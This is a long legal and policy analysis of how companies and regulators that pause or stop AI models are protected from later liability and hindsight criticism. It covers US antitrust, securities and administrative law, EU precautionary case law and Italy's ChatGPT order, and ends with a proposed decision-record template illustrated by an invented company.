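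Anthropic has this status, as the "PBC" in the name of the subscriber lawsuit *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026) indicates. OpenAI's business adopted it in October 2025 and agreed to further conditions with Delaware's attorney general. Those conditions require its directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security questions, and allow a committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company to halt a model's release. xAI, which made the Grok models before it became part of SpaceX, gave up its benefit status in 2024. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta are ordinary corporations.

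Public benefit corporation status permits caution more than it requires it. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue such a company for neglecting its stated purpose. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion, so only a few investors could bring such a case, but thousands could after a stock market listing. Some might complain that the board was too careful and others that it was reckless, though the lenient standard would favor the directors in either case.

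### Investors, customers and jobs

The business judgment rule covers the decision to pause, but not what the company tells investors about it. Suppose a listed company halts a training run in February and announces in March that its next model is on schedule. Even if the halt was sound, the announcement is false, and people who bought shares because of it may have a claim for securities fraud. They would have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Securities law also offers companies some protection against hindsight. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), Judge Henry Friendly rejected what he called "fraud by hindsight", meaning the inference that earlier optimism must have been a lie because bad news followed.

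The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to do. The company is liable for an important false statement in its registration document even if it believed the statement was true, and a federal protection for cautiously worded forecasts does not apply. A company with a safety framework should therefore tell investors beforehand that the framework may delay its products.

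Few customers have a contractual right to a model that a company has never released, so withholding one is legally safer than switching off a service that businesses already pay for. Many contracts excuse a supplier when something outside its control prevents it from performing, but a voluntary halt is within its control. A government order, such as the one that suspended Anthropic's new models in June, would usually be a better excuse.

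A company that restricts a product can also be sued if its advertising promised more. A California magistrate judge has let part of a lawsuit proceed over how much use Anthropic promised buyers of its expensive Claude plans, because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The case isn't about a safety decision, but a developer that cut its customers' usage to limit a danger could face the same complaint.

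Courts do even less to protect the careers of executives and directors. A board can normally replace a chief executive for any lawful reason, and shareholders can vote out directors. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but within days nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The directors had complained about his candour, so the dismissal was not clearly a precaution, but it shows that legal authority may be of little use to directors when employees and investors oppose them. Courts also cannot make customers return after they have switched to a rival.

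### When companies slow down together

Companies have much less legal protection when they coordinate with competitors. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers want to represent everyone in the US who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result.

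The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers do not allege that the companies' fears are fake, and that they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that the companies made the agreement "in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other leaders' replies were the acceptance, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the agreement by saying that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

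The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. American law generally protects such joint lobbying. The subscribers object to what they call a shortcut, in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani reports.

The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement. Several executives endorsed an essay, but nobody seems to have publicly promised a particular delay. Courts have long held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without evidence of a commitment between them. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, or soon will, which may be hard because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only two months later. No court seems to have ruled on these questions by early December 2026.

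The possible damages would still worry a company's lawyers. The subscribers want triple damages, which another antitrust statute, the Clayton Act, allows for violations of the Sherman Act. In a made-up example, if a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $1 each a month for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Each company that joined the agreement could have to pay the whole sum, with no right to recover a share from the others.

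The suit could also discourage executives from openly asking whether a joint precaution is legal. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Stan reports that the subscribers treat this exchange as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that argument, an executive who raises the legal question will give plaintiffs evidence against the company.

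A company that pauses alone should therefore keep proof that it decided alone. OpenAI's September pause came one week after the lawsuit, and someone could try to present it as part of the alleged pact. OpenAI has a good answer, because its own model had gained internet access five days before the announcement.

### Could companies agree to pause legally?

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examined the question three months before the lawsuit. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks a lot like one.

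Felstead applied this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
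| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits what the others can sell |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| A statute orders every company to stop at a set threshold | Low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

To work, a pause needs firm commitments, checks on whether everyone has stopped, and consequences for cheating. These same features would prove an illegal agreement. A voluntary pause is the safest legally, but Anthropic thinks it would achieve little because less careful companies would catch up.

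Safety may not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the transaction, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

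Felstead proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publish guidance on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason, or that Congress require a pause. Felstead does not want a general antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and several wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and published only a selection of answers, so those answers may not represent the profession's views. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, other fashionable social goals would soon do the same.

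Several of the Chamber's experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter would be useful, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* case. A 1984 law on joint research, later widened, limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses if the companies notify the government. It could cover shared safety tests, but probably not a pause, because it excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

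Officials in Washington have shown little interest in going further. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said as a personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption. When AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption anyway, the administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause that binds every competitor would also protect whoever was ahead when it began.

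### Can a later precaution prove earlier negligence?

A company that improves its safeguards after an accident may fear that a jury will treat the improvement as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly prevents this. A plaintiff cannot use a later measure that would have made the injury less likely to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. The official notes to the rule reject the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before", a phrase from an English judge in 1869.

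Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July breach. It could not use OpenAI's extra monitoring in August to prove that the company had been careless in July. But the rule allows the evidence for other purposes. Hugging Face could use it to contradict a witness, or to prove that better monitoring had been feasible or that OpenAI controlled the system, if OpenAI denied either.

Rule 407 covers only measures that a company takes *after* the injury in the lawsuit. If someone were hurt in October, OpenAI's August monitoring would fall outside the rule, and the victim could use it to argue that the company already knew about the danger. A precaution therefore gets less protection from the rule than a repair does. Many courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident, even when they exclude the changes it made as a result. California, where several of the big developers have their headquarters,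 has a similar rule for its own courts, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the rule does not apply when a plaintiff sues over a defective product without alleging negligence.

### California's and New York's AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

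The act does not require a developer to justify withholding a model, since the public report is due only on release, but it doesn't grant immunity for withholding one either. It helps indirectly when a company's published framework requires a halt, because continuing would then break the law and directors can tell shareholders that they had no lawful alternative. This protection is limited because companies write their own frameworks and the fine is at most $1 million per violation, far less than a pause that costs $200 million.

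SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who report a danger, including to a manager with authority over them, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. An employee who meets this standard when reporting does not lose protection if the danger later proves unreal. The act may not protect someone who recommends a delay merely because the company cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic could not with Claude Opus 4, because a gap in the evidence may not give them reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger.

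New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's 2025 version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, giving a cautious company a strong legal reason to withhold such a model. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties much like California's, including publishing a framework, and gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The act has no special protection for employees, but New York's general whistleblower law covers those who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

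### Subpoenas for safety documents

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC can demand such documents without first suing. Attorney-client privilege does not protect an engineer's risk assessment just because a lawyer received a copy.

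An investigator could compare a frank internal estimate of danger with what the company told customers at the time. If the two conflict, the company deserves to be held accountable. But employees who expect outsiders to read their memos may stop putting numbers in them or raise their worries only in conversation. That would weaken the company's legal position in Delaware, where directors rely on minutes and briefing papers to show that their decisions were informed.

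## What protects a regulator that orders a stop?

Courts in the European Union and the United States generally judge a stop order by the evidence and reasons the regulator had at the time. This standard protects officials well against a later complaint that the danger never appeared, if the law gave them the power to act and they recorded their reasons. It doesn't settle who should pay when a lawful order turns out to have been unnecessary.

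### The ban on British beef

In March 1996, scientists advising the British government announced that mad cow disease, or BSE, was "the most likely explanation" for a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. A week later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, banned Britain from exporting cattle and beef anywhere in the world. British farmers and meat traders challenged the ban, arguing that Britain already had safeguards and that certificates showing that meat came from healthy herds would have been enough.

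The European Court of Justice (1998), in *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food*, upheld the Commission's ban on British beef exports. It judged the ban by what the Commission knew in March 1996, when there was "great uncertainty" about the risk, and did not decide how dangerous the beef had been. It ruled that institutions need not wait until the "reality and seriousness" of a health risk are fully apparent. Because the Commission had wide discretion, the court would overturn its decision only for a manifest error, a misuse of its powers or a clear excess of them.

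The judges still checked the farmers' arguments against evidence from before the ban. Unannounced inspections, which began only in May 1995, had caught a significant proportion of slaughterhouses breaking the safety rules, so the Commission had good reason to doubt the existing safeguards. It also helped that the Commission had called the ban temporary and accepted the need to review it. The new disease has since killed about 180 people in Britain, far fewer than some scientists feared, but a court applying this standard today would uphold the ban for the same reasons.

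### When regulators reject scientific advice

In 1998 the Council of the EU, in which national governments vote, stopped farmers from using four antibiotics to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drugs and pass that resistance to people. Pfizer, the world's only maker of one of the four, sued. It had an unusually good argument, because the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that raised the concern, and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban.

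Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains why the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban anyway. Regulators can act without proving a danger, but not on "mere conjecture", and experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. Politicians then decide how much risk is acceptable, and can reject the scientists' advice if they give reasons of a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question". In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a parallel case about another of the antibiotics, the court judged the ban by the information available when the Council adopted it.

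The Covid-19 inquiries could have applied the same test to ministers who departed from expert advice.

Regulators sometimes lose. In *Artegodan*, another 2002 case, the Commission had withdrawn permission to sell certain slimming drugs after adopting a new way of assessing whether they worked. According to a summary on the legal database Lexploria, the Commission needed new data or a newly identified risk to do this.

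### The Commission's tests

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) tells officials how to apply the principle. It is guidance rather than law. Its main tests translate fairly easily into questions about an order to stop an AI service:

| Test | What it requires | A question about an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | A measure that fits the chosen level of protection and does not aim at zero risk | Would blocking one function be enough? |
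| Non-discrimination | The same treatment for comparable situations | Is an equally capable rival still on sale? |
| Consistency | Measures like those already taken in similar cases | What happened to the last model with this fault? |
| Costs and benefits | A comparison of acting and not acting, including effects other than money | Who relies on the service, and for what? |
| Review | Changes to the measure as evidence grows | What test result would end the order? |

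Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle has less force against this version, because officials must count the dangers of acting. But the review test has a gap, because the Commission ties the end of a measure to the growth of knowledge and not necessarily to a date. A regulator that commissions no research could therefore keep a ban in place indefinitely. The Commission partly anticipates this, because it wants research to continue and, in its account of the trade rules on food safety, rejects tight budgets and political priorities as excuses for long delays.

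It also calls for officials to consider the views of a credible minority of scientists. Well-known AI researchers disagree about nearly every serious danger, so a regulator could find respectable support for almost any stop. In practice, the comparison of costs and benefits would have to rule out most of the bad ones.

### The Chenery rule

American federal courts apply a broadly similar standard under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency overlooked an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. They normally consider only the record that the agency had when it decided, so they would not overturn an order because two years then passed without an accident, or uphold a weak one because an accident followed.

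The agency must also defend its decision in court using the reasons it gave at the time. This is the Chenery rule, named after two Supreme Court decisions. While a utility company was reorganising, its managers bought some of its preferred shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, citing old court decisions on trustees' duties. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the SEC's order, and refused to uphold it on grounds the SEC had not relied on. The SEC then reached the same result based on its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld its order in 1947.

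The rule still decides important cases. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended a programme that protected from deportation people who had come to the country illegally as children. In a short memo, it justified the decision on the ground that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary added policy reasons, but in 2020 the Supreme Court refused to consider them and overturned the decision.

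Suppose an AI regulator suspends a model because its engineers watched the model complete a simulated attack on a power company in three of ten attempts, but cites only "widespread public concern" in the order. The judge will assess the order on that reason alone, and will probably find it insufficient. The regulator can issue a second order that cites the test, as the SEC in effect did, but the model may be back on sale in the meantime. If the results are too dangerous to publish, the regulator can put them in the record and ask the judge to read them in private.

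Judges defer more to agencies where the science is uncertain, though how much depends on the statute. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency cut the lead in petrol without proof that lead from exhausts had already harmed people. Four years later, the Supreme Court struck down a strict limit on benzene in workplaces because the responsible agency had not found a significant risk.

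An agency also needs good reasons to end a precaution. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because officials had never considered requiring airbags alone.

### Suing the officials

Officials once had much less protection. In *Miller v. Horton* (1891), a local health board in Massachusetts had killed a horse it believed had glanders, an infectious disease that can also kill people. The horse turned out to be healthy. The state's highest court held the officials personally liable, even though they had acted in good faith and on orders, because the law allowed them to kill only infected horses.

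Someone who loses money through a federal official's carelessness must usually sue the government rather than the official. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows such suits, but its discretionary function exception excludes decisions that involve judgement about policy, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The exception covers false alarms. In 2008 the Food and Drug Administration warned people not to eat certain tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak, which investigators later linked mainly to peppers. Seaside Farm, a tomato grower in South Carolina, claimed to have lost about $15 million. A federal appeals court rejected its claim in 2016 because deciding when and how to warn the public was a matter of discretion.

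The exception does not cover officials who skip a required step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that had paralysed their baby, because officials had allegedly licensed it without test data the rules required. People can also sue officials personally for violating their constitutional rights, but usually only if courts had already clearly established the right.

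Companies can claim damages from EU institutions only for a "sufficiently serious breach" of the law. *Commission of the European Communities v CEVA Santé Animale SA* (2005), a case about a hormone in animal medicines, concerned how an institution's discretion affects that test. An institution with wide discretion is liable only if it manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion, so honestly overestimating a danger would rarely make it liable. None of these rules protects an official's job or an agency's budget.

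### Powers to stop an AI model

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request that the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand safety measures if an evaluation gives it serious and substantiated concern about large-scale harm in the EU. But the act largely exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run like the ones OpenAI paused.

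National authorities can act against AI systems, the finished products that people use. If a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the act, the authority can tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the system from the national market. Other countries then have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute.

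These national powers have also applied since August 2026, but many of the duties that a dangerous system might breach do not apply yet. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) describes a political deal in May that changed how parts of the act apply, particularly to industrial AI. The deal delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until at least December 2027. Bans on a few practices, including social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

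An order under either procedure must state its exact grounds. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues the order, though the authority can skip this step in an emergency.

Congress does not seem to have passed a comparable law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would keep advanced AI systems off the market unless their developers took part in federal testing. The government can still try to use older laws on exports, national security or consumer protection, and in June 2026 it made Anthropic suspend its new models for about 18 days. An order that short may well end before any court rules on it.

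Relying on an old law is risky for a regulator, because in 2024 American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In 2022, the Supreme Court had already blocked an emergency rule that required staff at large companies to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or take regular tests. The majority thought the workplace safety law did not authorise the rule, however serious the pandemic was.

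Britain has no dedicated power to stop an AI model either. If an emergency threatened serious damage to human welfare, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. A cyber security bill introduced in November 2025 would let the government give instructions to data centres and other important companies when national security is at risk.

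### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* (2023) gave broader grounds: OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, it had no adequate legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT produced false information about people, and OpenAI did not check that users were at least 13. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

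The president had acted alone under an urgent procedure, so the order would lapse unless the Garante's board ratified it within 30 days. The board ratified it on 8 April. Three days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante listed nine measures and promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had completed the first seven. Most of the measures were easy to check, such as publishing a privacy notice and asking users their age. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante said on 28 April that it had lifted the ban because of OpenAI's changes. The Garante's list was a much better exit condition than OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to resume training when it was "confident".

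The order was only partly precautionary. Whether OpenAI had a legal basis for using the data does not depend on whether harm followed. The ground about children was closer to a precaution, but the Garante's reasoning on it was thin. It did not estimate how many children used ChatGPT, weigh the burden on adults or explain why it could not give OpenAI a few days to add an age check.

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) records that software developers complained online about losing a tool they used every day. Researchers then tried to measure the loss by comparing Italians with other users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then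 recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that productivity was 6.4% lower during the ban, then returned to its earlier level. Over about 20 working days, a 6.4% loss is little more than one day's work per programmer. The 2024 study notes that Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, which may have reduced the loss. None of these figures covers students, translators or small businesses.

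The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign, after finding that OpenAI had never properly run the one the Garante demanded in April 2023. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, lost on jurisdiction. Under EU data protection law, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no such base when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and took the lead. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before then. The court ruled that the Garante should have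 handed the case to Ireland, because it was still open when Ireland took over. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) adds that other European authorities had sent their files to Ireland.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis, finds the ruling's reasoning unpersuasive and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement around a product's launch. A company could release a product, then set up a European base and escape the authority that had been investigating it.

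The annulment does not show that Italy overreacted in 2023, though people may cite it as proof. OpenAI had asked the court to cancel the 2024 decision, not the emergency order, and the Garante lost because it lacked the legal power to act, as Denmark's government did when it ordered its mink cull. The early criticism did not deter the Garante from acting again. It began 2025 by restricting the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, another chatbot, though that was before it lost in court (Garante, 2026). A national authority can still act urgently against a company that another EU country supervises, but its order then lasts three months at most.

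### Who should pay for an unneeded order?

Governments often owe no compensation for a lawful stop. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but in 2002 the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as a taking. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that Britain did not have to compensate fish farmers whose stock it had ordered destroyed to control disease. But in *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a US federal appeals court upheld compensation for turkey breeders whose healthy flock had lost much of its value under a bird flu quarantine.

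Governments sometimes compensate people anyway, as Denmark did with its mink farmers. The beef ban came with support for farmers and exporters, research and other measures, which together cost about 2.5 billion ecus (the unit that preceded the euro). The Commission argued that the judges should consider this spending when deciding whether the ban was proportionate. Compensation can therefore also help to defend a precaution in court.

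The obvious argument for compensation is that it seems unfair for one company and its customers to bear the whole cost of a stop that protects everyone. Compensation can also encourage people to report dangers. When the British government culls poultry because of bird flu, it pays for healthy birds but not for sick ones, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early receives more. An AI developer that expected some help with the cost of a stop might similarly tell a regulator sooner about a worrying test result.

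The case against compensating businesses for a stop with public money is stronger for AI companies than for farmers. A developer chooses to release a model of doubtful safety and keeps the profit if all goes well, so a promise that taxpayers will cover its losses from any stop would encourage it to take more risks. Lost profits are also very hard to estimate for a product that has been on sale for a week.

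Compensation could also make regulators too timid. In the earlier example, a $200 million stop prevents $800 million of damage on average, a net gain to society of $600 million. Suppose the regulator must pay the $200 million from its own budget whenever the danger proves unreal, as it does 95% of the time. It can expect to pay $190 million (0.95 × $200 million) and receives none of the benefit, so a regulator that looked only at its budget would never order the stop. Paying compensation from general taxation would remove most of this pressure.

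Compensating companies only for unneeded orders would also require someone to decide which orders were unneeded. The company would have a reason to argue that its model had been harmless, and the regulator would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

A better scheme would pay the same however things turned out. The government could cover part of a company's direct costs, such as refunds to customers, but not its lost profits. It could pay nothing to a company that had hidden test results or broken its own safety framework. A short stop would cost taxpayers little, but the cost would grow every month, which would give the finance ministry a reason to ask whether the stop was still necessary.

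## What should the record of a precautionary decision contain?

Courts, boards, inquiries and journalists can judge a precaution by the reasons behind it only if someone wrote those reasons down at the time. Britain's emergency services, police and civil servants already keep such records, and an AI company could borrow from all three.

### Logs, principles and directions

Police, fire and ambulance services in Britain follow the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). Under JESIP's *Joint Doctrine* (2024), commanders at a major incident make joint decisions in a repeating cycle. They gather information, assess the risks, check their legal powers and policies, compare options, act, and then use the results to update their information. Before acting, they ask what they expect to happen and whether the benefit is in proportion to the risk.

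Commanders' logs must contain at least the decision, the reasons for preferring it to other options, who has to do what by when, and the date and time. If commanders reject an option because it is illegal or unethical, they should still log it and explain why. They should also note any specialist advice they received, whether they followed it, and their reasons. Where possible, a trained "loggist" keeps the log, so that someone other than the decision-maker describes the decision.

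The example form, JESIP's *Joint Decision Log* (2016), has boxes for the situation, the risks, the policies, the options, the reasons and a later review, but none for probability, cost or disagreement. A company considering whether to delay a product by six weeks has plenty of time to record these, unlike a commander outside a burning building.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, addresses the problem of hindsight most directly. The fourth of the ten principles in its *Risk* (2013) is that risk decisions should be "judged by the quality of the decision making, not by the outcome". Whether harm follows therefore does not determine whether a decision was reasonable. The College mainly had in mind officers who take a sensible risk and see someone get hurt, but the principle applies equally to someone who takes a sensible precaution and sees nothing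 happen. The College advises officers to record the benefits and harms they identified, and how important and how likely they thought each one was.

British civil servants have a formal procedure for disagreeing with a minister. The most senior official in a government department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. This official checks big proposals for legality, propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a proposal fails and the minister still wants it, the official asks for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and then carries it out, with the minister taking responsibility. Since 2011 the presumption has been that these directions become public, according to *Ministerial Directions*, the government's published collection. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) rules out using a direction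 to authorise anything unlawful.

In June 2015, for example, the top official at the Cabinet Office, Richard Heaton, objected that a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company would be poor value for money. Ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed that August. Nobody could accuse Heaton of being wise after the event, and the ministers could not claim that he had failed to warn them. (The collapse doesn't by itself prove that the ministers were unreasonable, since they knew they were taking a gamble.)

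The procedure records an official's objection to spending money, but not an official's objection that the minister is spending too little on some danger. An AI company should cover both cases. The chief executive should sign for refusing a delay that the head of safety requests, and for approving one that the head of sales opposes.

### Ten fields

Each field in the record should help to answer an accusation that someone is likely to make later.

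| Field | What to write down | The later accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and gaps | Test results, and what nobody has tested | "They had nothing to go on" |
| Probability | A range and a best estimate, for a precisely described event | "Everyone knew it would never happen" |
| Size of the harm | A range, and whether anyone could undo the harm | "The danger was trivial" |
| Alternatives | Doing nothing, and at least one cheaper measure | "A smaller step would have been enough" |
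| Cost | The amount, and who pays it | "They were careless with other people's money" |
| Dissent | The best objection, in the objector's own words | "They ignored the people who were right" |
| Conflicts of interest | Who gains from the precaution, and who gains without it | "Safety was an excuse for a late product" |
| Decision-maker | A named person or body | "Nobody was responsible" |
| Exit condition | A finding or date that ends the precaution or forces a review | "They kept it going for no reason" |
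| Signs of error | Findings that would show the precaution was unneeded, and findings that would show it was unsound | "They would have defended it whatever happened" |

The probability is the hardest field to fill in and probably the most useful. Without a written number, executives are likely to misremember their own estimates once they know what happened. The record should also specify the event and the time period, because "a 4% risk of misuse" could mean anything from one rude email to a national disaster, over a week or the whole life of the product.

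An exit condition can end a precaution that was right from the start, much like the re-evaluation points that American auditors wanted after the 1976 swine flu programme. Signs of error concern whether the company should have taken the precaution at all. They need two parts, one for whether the delay was needed and one for whether the decision to delay was sound, because a delay that proves unneeded may still have been a sound decision.

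### A complete record

Suppose Brindle Systems, an invented company, is about to release its model Brindle 4 when a test goes badly. A new filter against misuse will be ready in six weeks.

| Field | Brindle's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Postpone the release of Brindle 4 by six weeks, from 4 May to 15 June 2027. We decided this at 16:30 on 28 April, wrote a first entry on 29 April and completed this record on 4 May. |
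| Decision-maker | Joan Pickett, chief executive. Colin Farr, company secretary, kept the record and had no say in the decision. |
| Evidence | Brindle 4 took control of a simulated hospital network in 4 of 20 attempts. Brindle 3 failed all 20. |
| Gaps | With only 20 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The simulation has no human defenders. We do not know how many criminals would try this. |
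| Probability | The chance that criminals would use Brindle 4 to shut down hospitals before 15 June, if we released it on 4 May: 1% to 10%, best estimate 4%. Six people made separate estimates (1%, 2%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 10%), and we took the median. |
| Size of the harm | $300 million to $3 billion, working figure $1 billion. Patients could die. |
| Effect of the delay | It would prevent about 75% of such attacks. In the other cases, the criminals would use another company's model. |
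| Cost | $20 million. We lose $14 million in sales and spend $2 million on tests. Customers lose about $4 million by waiting. |
| Alternatives | (a) Release on time and check every new customer's identity: costs $4 million, prevents 30%. (b) Release without the tools that let the model run programs: costs $14 million, prevents 50%. (c) Release as planned. |
| Reasons | At 4%, the delay prevents an expected $30 million of harm, a net benefit of $10 million. The net benefit is $8 million for (a) and $6 million for (b). Below about 3.6%, (a) would be better than the delay. |
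| Dissent | Meera Joshi, head of sales: "The real figure is nearer 2%. Check identities and launch." |
| Conflicts of interest | Pickett's and Joshi's bonuses depend on sales up to 30 June. The head of security, who asked for the delay, also runs the team building the filter. Brindle 4 had passed every other release check by 23 April. |
| Exit condition | On 12 May an outside firm will report on 100 more attempts. If fewer than five succeed, we will cut our best estimate to about 2% and release that week with identity checks. Otherwise the delay ends on 15 June unless Pickett signs a new record. |
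| Signs of error | Unneeded: the outside firm finds that a fault in the simulation let the model in. Unsound: one of us knew about that fault by 28 April, or we could have finished the filter by 4 May. A summer without attacks on hospitals will show neither. |

One reason to trust this record is that it does not make the delay look obviously right. The delay is worth its cost only if the probability is above about 2.7%, and that figure is well inside the company's range, so Joshi had a reasonable case. A reviewer in 2029 could still conclude that Pickett chose badly, but only by disputing a number or preferring a different option, not just by pointing out that no hospital closed.

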